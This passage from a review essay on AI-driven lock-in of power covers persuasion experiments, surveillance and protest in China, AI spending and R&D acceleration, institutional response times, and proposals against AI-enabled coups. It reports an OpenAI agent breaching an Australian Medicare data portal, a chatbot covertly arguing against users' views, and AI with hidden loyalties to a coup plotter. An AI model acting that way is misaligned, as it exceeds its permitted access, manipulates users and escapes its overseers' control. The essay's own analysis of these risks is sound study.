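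Their formal model has one AI and N − 1 people, all trying to estimate an unknown number. At each step, every person makes a new measurement with some random error and combines all their measurements so far with the AI's latest estimate. The AI combines the estimates of all the people. More certain estimates count for more, but the AI multiplies each person's certainty by a trust factor λ₁, and people multiply the AI's certainty by a trust factor λ₂. A factor of 1 leaves the certainty unchanged, and a factor of 0.1 reduces it to a tenth.

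The trouble is that the AI's certainty already includes what it learned from the people, so they count the same evidence twice. Each round trip from the people to the AI and back multiplies this recycled certainty by

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

If the result is below 1, the recycled certainty fades, and new measurements gradually bring everyone to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled certainty grows exponentially while the evidence from new measurements grows only at a steady rate, so errors from the first few steps are never corrected. With 100 people, trust factors just above 0.1 in both directions are enough to push the result above 1. In simulations, beliefs moved towards the truth when the result was 0.9 and settled on a false value in every run when it was 1.1.

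The proof shows that the final belief will be wrong, but not by how much. The random errors of many people tend to cancel out, so a large population could settle on an answer very close to the truth. The people in the model also never talk to each other. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and abilities that AI acquires from sources other than its users would pull beliefs away from lock-in. They add that having many users doesn't automatically push a society over the threshold, because people tend to trust each member of a group less as the group grows.

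The team also simulated the loop in ordinary language. A small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. It also played an expert who saw everyone's opinions and announced a summary. Opinions moved towards one extreme on all four topics and in all eight runs. The convergence may partly reflect GPT-4.1-Nano's own tendencies, because it played every part, and Li and Hai found in their work on AI committees that copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. The simulated people also received no new evidence that might have changed their minds.

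Qiu and colleagues analysed about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. They grouped the ideas in users' messages into a tree of related concepts and measured diversity by how widely the ideas about morality, politics and religion were spread across the tree. This diversity fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the cheaper GPT-3.5 Turbo.

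On the main measure, the trend in diversity also turned downwards at each of three dates when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Gradual changes in who used the site could not easily explain such sudden turns. The researchers followed the most active 1% of users and found lower diversity after the switches on all six measures, but only two of these results were statistically significant. They don't know why the drops occurred and call for randomised experiments. The range of subjects people bring to a chatbot is also an indirect measure of what they believe, since someone who starts using it mainly for essays on one religion has not necessarily changed their beliefs.

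How much people trust the AI matters a great deal in the formal model. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments on a related question. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who argued against them. A language model wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed the partner was a person, while others knew it was AI. Participants argued back less when they thought their partner was AI, so the partner persuaded them more. Many saw no point in arguing, because they assumed an AI's position was fixed.

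### How far AI can shift opinion

A feedback loop could narrow opinion without anyone intending it, but a government or company could also use AI to persuade people deliberately. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader. 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a person arguing for it, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. A control group chatted about something unrelated to politics.

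| Human persuaders | Shift in agreement compared with control group | Further shift achieved by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them didn't close the gap. The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when the researchers made it write as briefly and as slowly as a person. Without these limits, it made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with 12 under them. The total number of claims was a better predictor of how persuasive a conversation was than the number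 of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

AI also affected how much people gave to charity. In a separate experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers with experience of fundraising for the charity raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI raised it by 21.3 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on political behaviour.

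The effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. An earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), found that 36% to 42% of the effect remained after one month.

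These conversations also differed from ordinary chatbot use because researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a persuader. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something closer to daily life. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

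Eight weeks of secret argument moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political argument. Tadepalli (2026) likewise argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that strong results in studies have not translated into real-world persuasion.

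A one-point shift could still decide a close election, but it is far too small to give a whole population the same values. AI may also be better at weakening opinions than at strengthening them. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* found that conversations with AI made people less confident in their political views for up to 21 days, but found no sign that AI could make people more confident, even when instructed to. If this holds generally, persuasive AI would help a ruler demoralise opponents more than create loyal supporters. The finding also casts some doubt on the growing certainty that Qiu and colleagues predict, although their loop involves many exchanges over a long period rather than a single conversation.

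Several experiments found that simple measures weaken AI persuasion. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued for or against it. The AI could substantially raise or lower their belief. But later corrections reversed the increase, and instructing the AI to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that an AI persuaded people less when they knew it intended to persuade them. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), a general warning before the conversation gave people some protection.

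Someone has to put all these defences in place. A government that controlled the main AI models and wanted to influence its citizens would have no reason to include the warning or the instruction to be accurate. Corrections would work only if people could still get them from someone else.

Control over the models could matter even if everyone had equal access to them. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that AI suppliers could tilt public debate by deciding which positions their models will argue for. Models' willingness to argue for a position already varies. In tests for *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, one OpenAI model refused to argue for a flat tax in five of ten trials. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven models in experiments with 19,145 people and found that Claude models were the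 most persuasive and Grok the least. If rival campaigns had equally good AI, some of their efforts would cancel out, but a supplier's choice about what its model will argue would affect all of them.

### Influence through delegated work

AI had a much larger effect when people used it to do a job. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 specialists in causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect, to analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. The analysis involved four decisions, each with two defensible options. A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each decision, and the agent then made the best honest case for that option.

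The specialists took the agent's side in 86% of these decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance. More than half of them considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The agent also had a randomly chosen preference about the final recommendation, which had a smaller effect that may have been due to chance. But knowing only which options the agent had been assigned to favour in the four earlier decisions was enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one.

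An AI swayed experts easily, but eight weeks of secret argument hardly moved the public. One likely reason is that the public already had a view on the economic policy, while the experts had to settle technical questions on which they may have had no firm opinion. The experts also had to choose something to finish the job, and the agent's preference was the easiest option to accept.

The experiment gave different specialists agents with different preferences, but in practice many analysts would use the same model and receive the same advice. Two analysts who chose at random between two options on each of four decisions would agree on all four about 6% of the time. If they instead used the same agent and each independently followed its advice 86% of the time, they would do so about 33% of the time.

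This kind of influence may matter more for de facto lock-in than political persuasion does. A model's preferences could shape thousands of studies, budgets and policies without changing anyone's political views, and the people responsible might not remember that the AI had advised them. But the specialists in the trial were choosing between reasonable options, so the trial doesn't show that they would have followed seriously mistaken advice from the agent. It also doesn't show that they would have kept to their decision if a colleague had challenged it.

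### Effects over decades and the pace of change

Hackenburg and colleagues' ten-month follow-up is the longest in any of these persuasion experiments. The training experiments follow models through a few stages of training, but not through a long series of models that each help train the next. Lock-in depends on what happens over decades or centuries, and a small difference in how quickly an effect fades would matter a great deal over that time.

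Suppose chatbots shift opinion on some question by one point every eight weeks. If the effect never faded, the shifts would add up to 65 points in ten years. If 70% of the accumulated change faded before each new shift, the total would level off at about 1.4 points. The follow-ups suggest that the second case is closer to what happens after a single conversation, but people may hold views more firmly if they hear them from childhood, or if everyone around them hears the same thing.

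None of the experiments in this section varies the speed of AI progress. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed an AI's replies, but that is different from slowing the arrival of more capable AI. A proper test would give groups the same AI improvements at different rates and check whether the groups that receive them more slowly find and correct more problems.

In Qiu and colleagues' formal model, whether beliefs lock in depends on how many people there are and how much they and the AI trust each other, not on how quickly they exchange views. But faster exchanges leave people less time to gather evidence first. If each round trip multiplies recycled certainty by 1.1, that certainty doubles about every seven round trips. People then have about seven years to collect new evidence before each doubling if there is one round trip a year, but only about seven months if there is one a month. Researchers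 could test this by retraining chatbots on their users' messages at different intervals, then giving the users evidence that their shared view was wrong.

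## What AI already in use shows

Police forces, companies and governments already use AI, so researchers can check parts of the argument against real events. They can study whether AI helps governments suppress protest, whether wealth and ability are concentrating in a few companies, how fast AI is improving, and how long institutions take to react. Most of the records cover only a few years, which is too short to prove that anything is permanent, but they can show whether an advantage is growing and whether anyone has lost one.

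### Facial recognition and protest in China

The most detailed evidence on enforcement comes from China. For *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used a database of news reports to identify 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They also searched almost three million government contracts for purchases from 7,837 firms that make facial-recognition AI, and found 28,023 contracts with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

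Police buy more AI where they expect trouble, so simply comparing places with more and less AI would be misleading. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects whether a protest goes ahead on a given day but not how much facial recognition the police already own. They started with 18 weather variables and used a statistical procedure to pick the conditions that best predicted local unrest, mostly in combination with whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day.

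Unrest led police to buy more AI. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation, a measure of its usual variation, was followed by about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition contracts the next quarter. The estimated effect was 0.35 to 0.38 using only the unrest that weather predicted. This larger estimate is fragile because the method splits the data at random, and the median across 100 splits was 0.24. Police also bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying AI, they were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol.

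The AI also seems to have reduced protest. Where the police had built up one standard deviation more facial recognition, weather that favoured protest brought about a quarter fewer extra protests. Facial recognition and cameras together cut the weather's effect by at least half, while cameras alone did not reduce unrest. AI bought by public hospitals, banks and schools made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't only due to some local governments being well run and keen on new technology.

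Beraja and colleagues found benefits for the suppliers too. Two years after a firm won its first contract from a security agency in an area with recent unrest, it had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49%. Some of these were for commercial customers. The firm also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Governments that buy AI to control protest may therefore help improve the AI they buy next.

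The weather in the study is close to random, but the amount of AI the police own is not, so something else about the places with more AI might explain why they stay calm. Neighbouring areas also share their weather, and the margins of error allow for similarities within each area over time but not between neighbours, so they may be too narrow. Morgan Kelly found the same kind of problem in research on old institutions. Censorship could also distort news reports of unrest, although the results were similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in sensitivity.

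Beraja and colleagues describe a possible equilibrium in which AI strengthens an autocracy and the autocracy pays for better AI. They add that this outcome isn't inevitable and that China's stability does not rest mainly on AI. Their results also suggest that the cycle could slow itself. Police purchases of AI rose most in the quarter after unrest and then fell back, so if AI prevents unrest, the police have less reason to buy more. Earlier purchases would still leave the police with the AI they bought and the firms with what they learned.

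A quarter fewer protests on days that favour protest is a real advantage for a government, but it is far from permanent control. The advantage would be eroding if protest slowly returned to its earlier level in the areas that had owned the technology longest, because protesters had learned to avoid it. Protest might also return where a local government let its contracts lapse. If the effect instead grew with each year of use, even during economic crises, that would be early evidence of entrenchment.

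### Newer evidence on AI and repression

*Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, a conference paper from August 2026, also finds that facial recognition matters more than cameras in limiting protest. Researchers used AI to find surveillance cameras in 8.2 million street-view images of China and compared their locations with those of 136,330 protests. Cameras reduced protest only within about 200 metres in the most heavily watched places, and some protests may have moved a few streets away. Cities with more facial recognition had fewer protests overall, especially where cameras were also dense.

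The researchers suggest that people behave carefully in front of a camera, while facial recognition lets the police identify organisers and stop them before a protest grows. The finding about cities is a correlation, and cities that buy the technology may differ in other ways. But if the explanation is right, the technology harms movements most in the early stages of organising, when they are still small enough to stop.

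Yet people in China still protest, and they seem to have done so more often in 2025. Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* recorded 5,343 acts of dissent that year, 44% more than in 2024. Many were about unpaid wages or property. In the second quarter of 2026, it recorded 846 acts, 45% fewer than a year earlier, but Freedom House thinks censorship explains much of the fall. In February, China's internet regulator told social media platforms to remove content that "incites negative feelings", and the number of protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by an estimated 50%. If researchers learned of each protest from a single post, censorship on that scale could explain the whole decline even if the number of protests stayed the same.

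The 2025 figures are evidence that surveillance has not ended collective action in China. They are weaker evidence about organised opposition to the government, because officials may tolerate a crowd demanding its wages and still stop a national movement. The 2026 figures suggest that lock-in could be hard to detect as it happens, because a government that becomes better at control may also become better at hiding how much discontent remains.

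Some surveillance began as a convenience. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* describes Sfera, one of the six systems that Sania and colleagues traced. Passengers on the Moscow Metro use it to pay with their faces, and the police have used it to identify people who had protested against the government. Chen and Zhan (2025), in *When Does Surveillance Trigger Resistance*, propose that people's reactions to surveillance depend on how intrusive it is and on whether they know the state means to control them. People may put up little resistance to a payment system because its political use is not obvious when they sign up.

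Language models could make it easier to combine such records. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) points out that widely available models can classify text, analyse social networks and write code, tasks that state surveillance systems already rely on. *China's Surveillance Moves Overseas* (2026) analyses leaked files from the Chinese firm Geedge Networks, which describe a system that merges each citizen's internet traffic, location and social connections into one profile.

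Governments can buy these tools without being able to build them. According to iAfrica, a report from the Institute of Development Studies found that 11 African governments had spent at least $2 billion on Chinese-built surveillance technology. These governments may depend on foreign firms for repairs and updates, which would make their advantage easier to reverse than China's if the supplier or its government wanted to.

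None of this evidence covers the case that matters most, in which a regime survives a crisis that would have brought it down without AI. Protests ended the rule of about a quarter of the long-serving autocrats Kendall-Taylor and Frantz studied. If AI makes such rulers much safer, protests should remove fewer of them in countries with extensive surveillance than in similar countries without it. Only a few long-serving autocrats leave office in any year, so this comparison may take decades.

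### Spending, prices and wages

Developing the best AI has become so expensive that few companies or governments could now start competing. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is an annual rate of almost $40 billion, about 90 times what it spent in 2023. Its spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

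Faster progress has not given OpenAI a permanent lead over other AI companies. A recent comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread on LessWrong, describes how the lead changed hands on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, which put it ahead for a while. Anthropic's progress did the same in late 2025, and it took the lead, so OpenAI lost first place within two years.

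AI is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The rate depends on the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates that range from about threefold a year on one mathematics benchmark to a thousandfold at some levels of performance.

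Lower prices help the richest buyers as well, though. If prices fall 13-fold in a year, someone with a fixed budget can buy 13 times as much AI work of the same quality. A company that also quadruples its spending can buy 52 times as much. The small buyer is much better off but has fallen further behind. Spending can't keep growing this fast for long, since three more years of fourfold growth would take Anthropic's spending to about $2.5 trillion a year.

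Cheaper AI would also make surveillance cheaper. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman put the computing cost of watching one person all the time at $87,600 a year and considered how far it might fall over a decade. If it fell 13-fold a year, the annual cost would be about $520 after two years and $40 after three. The 13-fold rate comes from Epoch's measurements of the cost of answering test questions, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of surveillance. But falling prices weaken the case that a few companies will keep AI to themselves and strengthen the case that any government will be able to afford constant monitoring.

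Open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, spread AI capabilities more directly. The best are some months behind the leading models. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* found that even open models small enough for a home computer with a good graphics card were a year or less behind. Epoch concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage if it stopped improving its models.

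Publishing a model's weights is irreversible because nobody can recall every copy. Other people will keep the abilities the model had at release, even if a government later bans it, but they aren't guaranteed access to anything newer. The next release depends on a developer that can afford to train a model and is willing to give it away. The danger of lock-in would be rising if the gap between open and closed models widened from months to years, or if the best developers stopped selling their newest models and used them only internally.

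Wages are a measure of how much the economy still depends on people. International Business Times reported in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) that employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. 2026 is on track to be the first year that share has been below half since records began in 1929.

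Kulveit and colleagues would expect employees' share of income to fall if AI were replacing workers, but the fall doesn't establish that AI is the cause. Profits, interest and rents also affect the share. Employees still receive almost half of all income, so the government still needs their taxes and most employers still need their work. The share could recover if companies had to compete harder for staff. The fall would be evidence of a lasting change if it continued for many years, was steepest in the industries that use the most AI, and did not stop when workers were scarce.

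On current evidence, the leading companies are far ahead of everyone else, but none has a secure lead over the others. One company's lead could become permanent only if something stopped its rivals from catching up, such as the accelerating growth discussed earlier or the company successfully using a temporary lead against them.

### How fast AI is improving

The most dramatic sign of acceleration is in pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it for particular tasks. In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He acknowledged that this would help competitors but thought the need for shared safety measures was more important. The data covered 13 models released since 2022, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

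Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, which is about seven times as fast. They published the analysis with METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models.

In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) suggests a less alarming explanation, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem. On this account, the model it released around March 2026 combined two years of research, and the company could then quickly use computing power that had been available all along. If so, the catch-up was a one-time gain, and the loss should soon return to a slower decline.

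Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code. Broader indexes of capability have not shown the same sudden change. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

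Evidence from Anthropic suggests a smaller acceleration. METR staff spent 11 weeks there, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that the company's scores on a version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Different ways of analysing the benchmarks gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models gave 1.4.

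METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the researchers ruled out faster growth in computing power as the explanation and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. But most of the tasks had clear answers, so the result may not apply to messier work. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

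nostalgebraist doubts that AI assistance is the right explanation. OpenAI's similar speed-up in 2024 came before AI agents were good enough to help much with research, and people attributed it to the large-scale reinforcement learning behind "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before they answer. Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same method a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also found an acceleration around the time reasoning models appeared. One measure showed none, perhaps because it gave models only five attempts and no outside tools.

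Google DeepMind's experience partly supports the doubters. In *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), Decrypt reported that the company had found no significant speed-up in its progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an above-trend score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International).

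Both statements could be true. AI might contribute a great deal to each new model while only replacing other sources of progress that have become harder to find. The company's situation may also have changed in the weeks between the report and the interview. In any case, the amount of code AI writes is a poor measure of how much faster research is going. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, Anthropic's contributors now complete eight times as much code a day as before AI, but a METR researcher inferred from this that each contributor had become only somewhat more than twice as productive.

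The most important question for lock-in is whether the acceleration compounds. If the pace of progress doubled once and then held steady, the next three years would bring six years' worth of progress at the old pace. If it doubled again each year, they would bring 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 years' worth, and a small lead could keep growing. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, warns that simply extrapolating a compounding acceleration leads to superintelligence within a year.

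Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, is more cautious about that step. He now expects AI to automate AI research sooner, but has only moderately raised his estimate of the chance of an intelligence explosion. Progress has roughly doubled in speed without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which is evidence against the most pessimistic economists' views. A shortage could still appear, since AI researchers may produce ideas faster than anyone can test them.

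Progress has probably sped up at some leading companies. The roughly twofold speedup reported for Anthropic is more informative than the sevenfold one for OpenAI, because the Anthropic figure measures what models can do. In nostalgebraist's description of the data, the speed of progress jumped once at each company and was roughly steady before and after. So far, that pattern fits a single improvement at least as well as a self-sustaining process.

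A fast pace itself can be reversed. Companies could run out of money, chips or good ideas, which would slow progress. The next few years of data should help distinguish the explanations. If OpenAI's loss went back to falling by about 0.022 a year, that would support gw. If speeds at several companies kept rising while spending on computing power grew no faster than before, a feedback loop would be much harder to dismiss.

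### How long institutions take to respond

Institutions can't respond to what they don't know about. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent breached an Australian data portal for Medicare, the public health insurance system. The government did not hear about it until September, so officials could not investigate the breach or change any rules in response before then. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

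Even experts with unusual access may publish an assessment of AI models months after the date it covers. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published this view on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July.

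Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". A company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. In a securities filing that November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, though Cotra thinks it already had. If nobody can tell when a company reaches the threshold, it doesn't give people time to prepare.

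American states have started to require faster reporting of AI safety incidents. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025 and the governor signed in December, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).

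Illinois went further with SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026. The law takes effect at the start of 2027 but doesn't require independent audits until 2028. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

If AI now improves twice as fast as before, each delay covers twice as much progress as it used to:

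| Response | Delay | Equivalent at the earlier pace |
|---|---|---|
| Australian government learns of the Medicare breach | about 3 months | 6 months |
| California's law, from signature to effect | about 3 months | 6 months |
| New York's law, from signature to effect | about 12 months | 2 years |
| Illinois law, from signature to first required audits | about 18 months | 3 years |

The last figure would be about 20 months at the low end of METR's range for Anthropic and more than four years at the high end. When Forethought described the software feedback loop, training a new leading model took about three months. At that rate, a company could train six in a row between the signing of the Illinois law and the first audits.

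These delays leave out the time it took to draft and negotiate the laws, but they also make the states look slower than they were in some respects. Legislators acted before any AI disaster forced them to, and companies can start preparing for a law before it takes effect. Unlike a rule about one particular model, a general requirement to report incidents or submit to audits doesn't become obsolete whenever a new model appears.

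The laws may still be too weak to change much. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, which is about what Anthropic spends on computing every 13 minutes. The reporting deadlines might not have helped Australia, since they require companies to inform state authorities, not every foreign government whose systems an AI has entered.

Some institutions have reacted within days. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic published an attack that one of its models had found on HAWK, a proposed US standard for digital signatures. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (PostQuantum.com, September 2026) reports that HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal the next day. On 30 November, Anthropic published AI-generated results on the mathematics behind other new encryption standards. Three days later, the US standards agency said in its *NIST Statement on Implications of Recent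 Research on Cryptographic Security* (December 2026) that it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

Unlike most regulators, cryptographers already had experts who knew the subject, a public process for judging attacks, and results they could check. Nobody was using HAWK yet, so withdrawing it caused little disruption, which is the situation Collingridge recommended for any new technology. Replacing a signature scheme that millions of devices already relied on would have taken years, even if the experts had agreed quickly.

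A fast government response doesn't always keep choices open. China's internet regulator quickly ordered platforms to hide discontent, and the number of protest posts fell within weeks or months. A government with central control over a few large companies can respond faster than a legislature that has to debate, but citizens may find it harder to correct what that government does.

The record therefore shows that legislatures act more slowly than AI develops, but not that they can no longer govern it. All of the American laws can still be amended, and it is too early for any of them to have failed. If they work, we should see companies report incidents within days and auditors sometimes make a company delay or withdraw a model. It would be a worse sign than slow legislation if a company committed a serious violation that everyone knew about, and no government could stop it because its own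 agencies depended on that company.

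## Proposals to keep options open

When AI develops faster than legislators can respond, governments and companies can either limit how people use it or slow its development. If limits on use work, people still get new medicines and other benefits as soon as AI can deliver them. A slowdown delays those benefits but gives institutions more time. It also needs far more cooperation, and critics think it could also entrench somebody's power.

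### Safeguards against coups

Part of the argument against separation is that obedient AI will serve whoever commands it. Safeguards against coups are meant to prevent this by making AI answer to the law instead of to one person.

Davidson and colleagues, who identified the risk factors for AI-enabled coups, want AI companies to enforce rules against misuse, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their best systems with several other groups. They want governments to adopt principles for their own use of AI, supervise the leading AI projects more closely, and buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), MacAskill suggests that AI should also refuse to help with a coup, and that AI companies' internal security should restrict even senior executives.

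If a president ordered military robots to surround the legislature before a vote, robots trained to follow the law would refuse, as some soldiers would today. It is harder to decide what robots should do when people dispute whether an order is legal, for example if the president declares an emergency and claims the power to detain legislators. Somebody has to decide beforehand whose reading of the law the robots will follow. MacAskill wants several branches of government to share oversight of military AI. If the courts and the legislature both had to approve any change to the robots' instructions, a president could not quietly rewrite them.

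Having several suppliers helps only if no single supplier's machines could carry out a coup alone. Suppose each supplier has an independent 10% chance of having built in a hidden loyalty to the same plotter. With one supplier, the risk is 10%. With three suppliers and a plot that needs machines from at least two of them, the risk falls to about 3%. But if any one supplier's machines would be enough, it rises to 27%. More suppliers would also help much less if they all built on the same underlying model, or if a president could demand personal loyalty from all of them.

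These safeguards would barely slow AI research, but they would slow the adoption of AI by armed forces, so a government that feared a rival might skip them. Heads of government and of AI companies are best placed to defeat the safeguards, and they would give up some of their own power by adopting them. They may be more willing to do that now, while none of them can be sure of ending up with the most power.

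MacAskill has other proposals for countries where power is already concentrated or is slowly becoming so. Citizens of democracies could have superintelligent advisers to help them protect their share of power. People in autocracies could have communication and planning tools that even governments with advanced AI would find hard to censor. These tools would help movements while they are small, which is when facial recognition in China seems to harm them most. But they would also help people build weapons in secret.

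### Laws that expire

Whether a temporary measure lasts depends partly on which side needs a majority. Opponents need one to repeal a permanent law. If the law expires unless the legislature renews it, supporters need one instead, so an evenly divided legislature would let it lapse. MacAskill therefore wants every major new law or institution to end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless legislators authorise it again.

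Thomas Jefferson proposed a similar rule in a letter to James Madison in 1789, under which every law and constitution would expire after about 19 years. He calculated from mortality tables that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. Most of the people who had made a law would be gone, and continuing to enforce it would be "an act of force and not of right". Madison replied that a government renewed so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that the country might be left with no government if people failed to agree in time.

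Jefferson's method would set a much later date if AI-driven medicine stopped ageing. At the risk of death that Bostrom assumes after a successful launch of superintelligence, it would take almost a thousand years for half of the adults to die, so legislators would need another way to choose the date.

One option is to link a law's expiry date to the pace of change. MacAskill suggests that a law could expire after computers have done a certain amount of computation. Suppose the limit is ten times the amount done in the law's first year. If the yearly amount stays the same, the law lasts ten years. If it doubles every year, the law expires during the fourth year.

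Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, shows that an explicitly temporary arrangement can work. Its members founded it in 1964 under "interim agreements". Negotiations over permanent terms began in 1969, and the "definitive agreements" came into force in 1973. MacAskill argues that other countries were more willing to join the United States because the first terms were temporary.

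Intelsat shows that temporary measures don't always last, but its members had advantages that the parties to an AI agreement might lack. A satellite link needs a ground station at the other end, so the United States still needed partners when it renegotiated. A country that built superintelligence under interim terms might not need anyone by then. Intelsat's interim terms also applied for about nine years, which is a long time in AI development. If interim terms stay in force until the members agree on new ones, whoever benefits from them can delay the negotiations.

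MacAskill thinks temporary commitments make the most sense where people don't yet know enough to choose well. His examples are what rights AI systems should have, how to use resources in space, and how to govern a national or international project to build AGI.

Expiry dates work better for laws that grant power than for laws that limit it. If a ban on secretly loyal AI needed renewing every 20 years, a ruler who wanted such AI would only have to block one vote. Even a law that grants emergency powers ends on time only if the legislature is free to refuse renewal and the police and army accept its decision. A ruler with a loyal AI army could ignore the date. Expiry dates therefore depend on safeguards against coups, or on AI enforcers that stop obeying when their legal authority runs out.

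### Holding back from space

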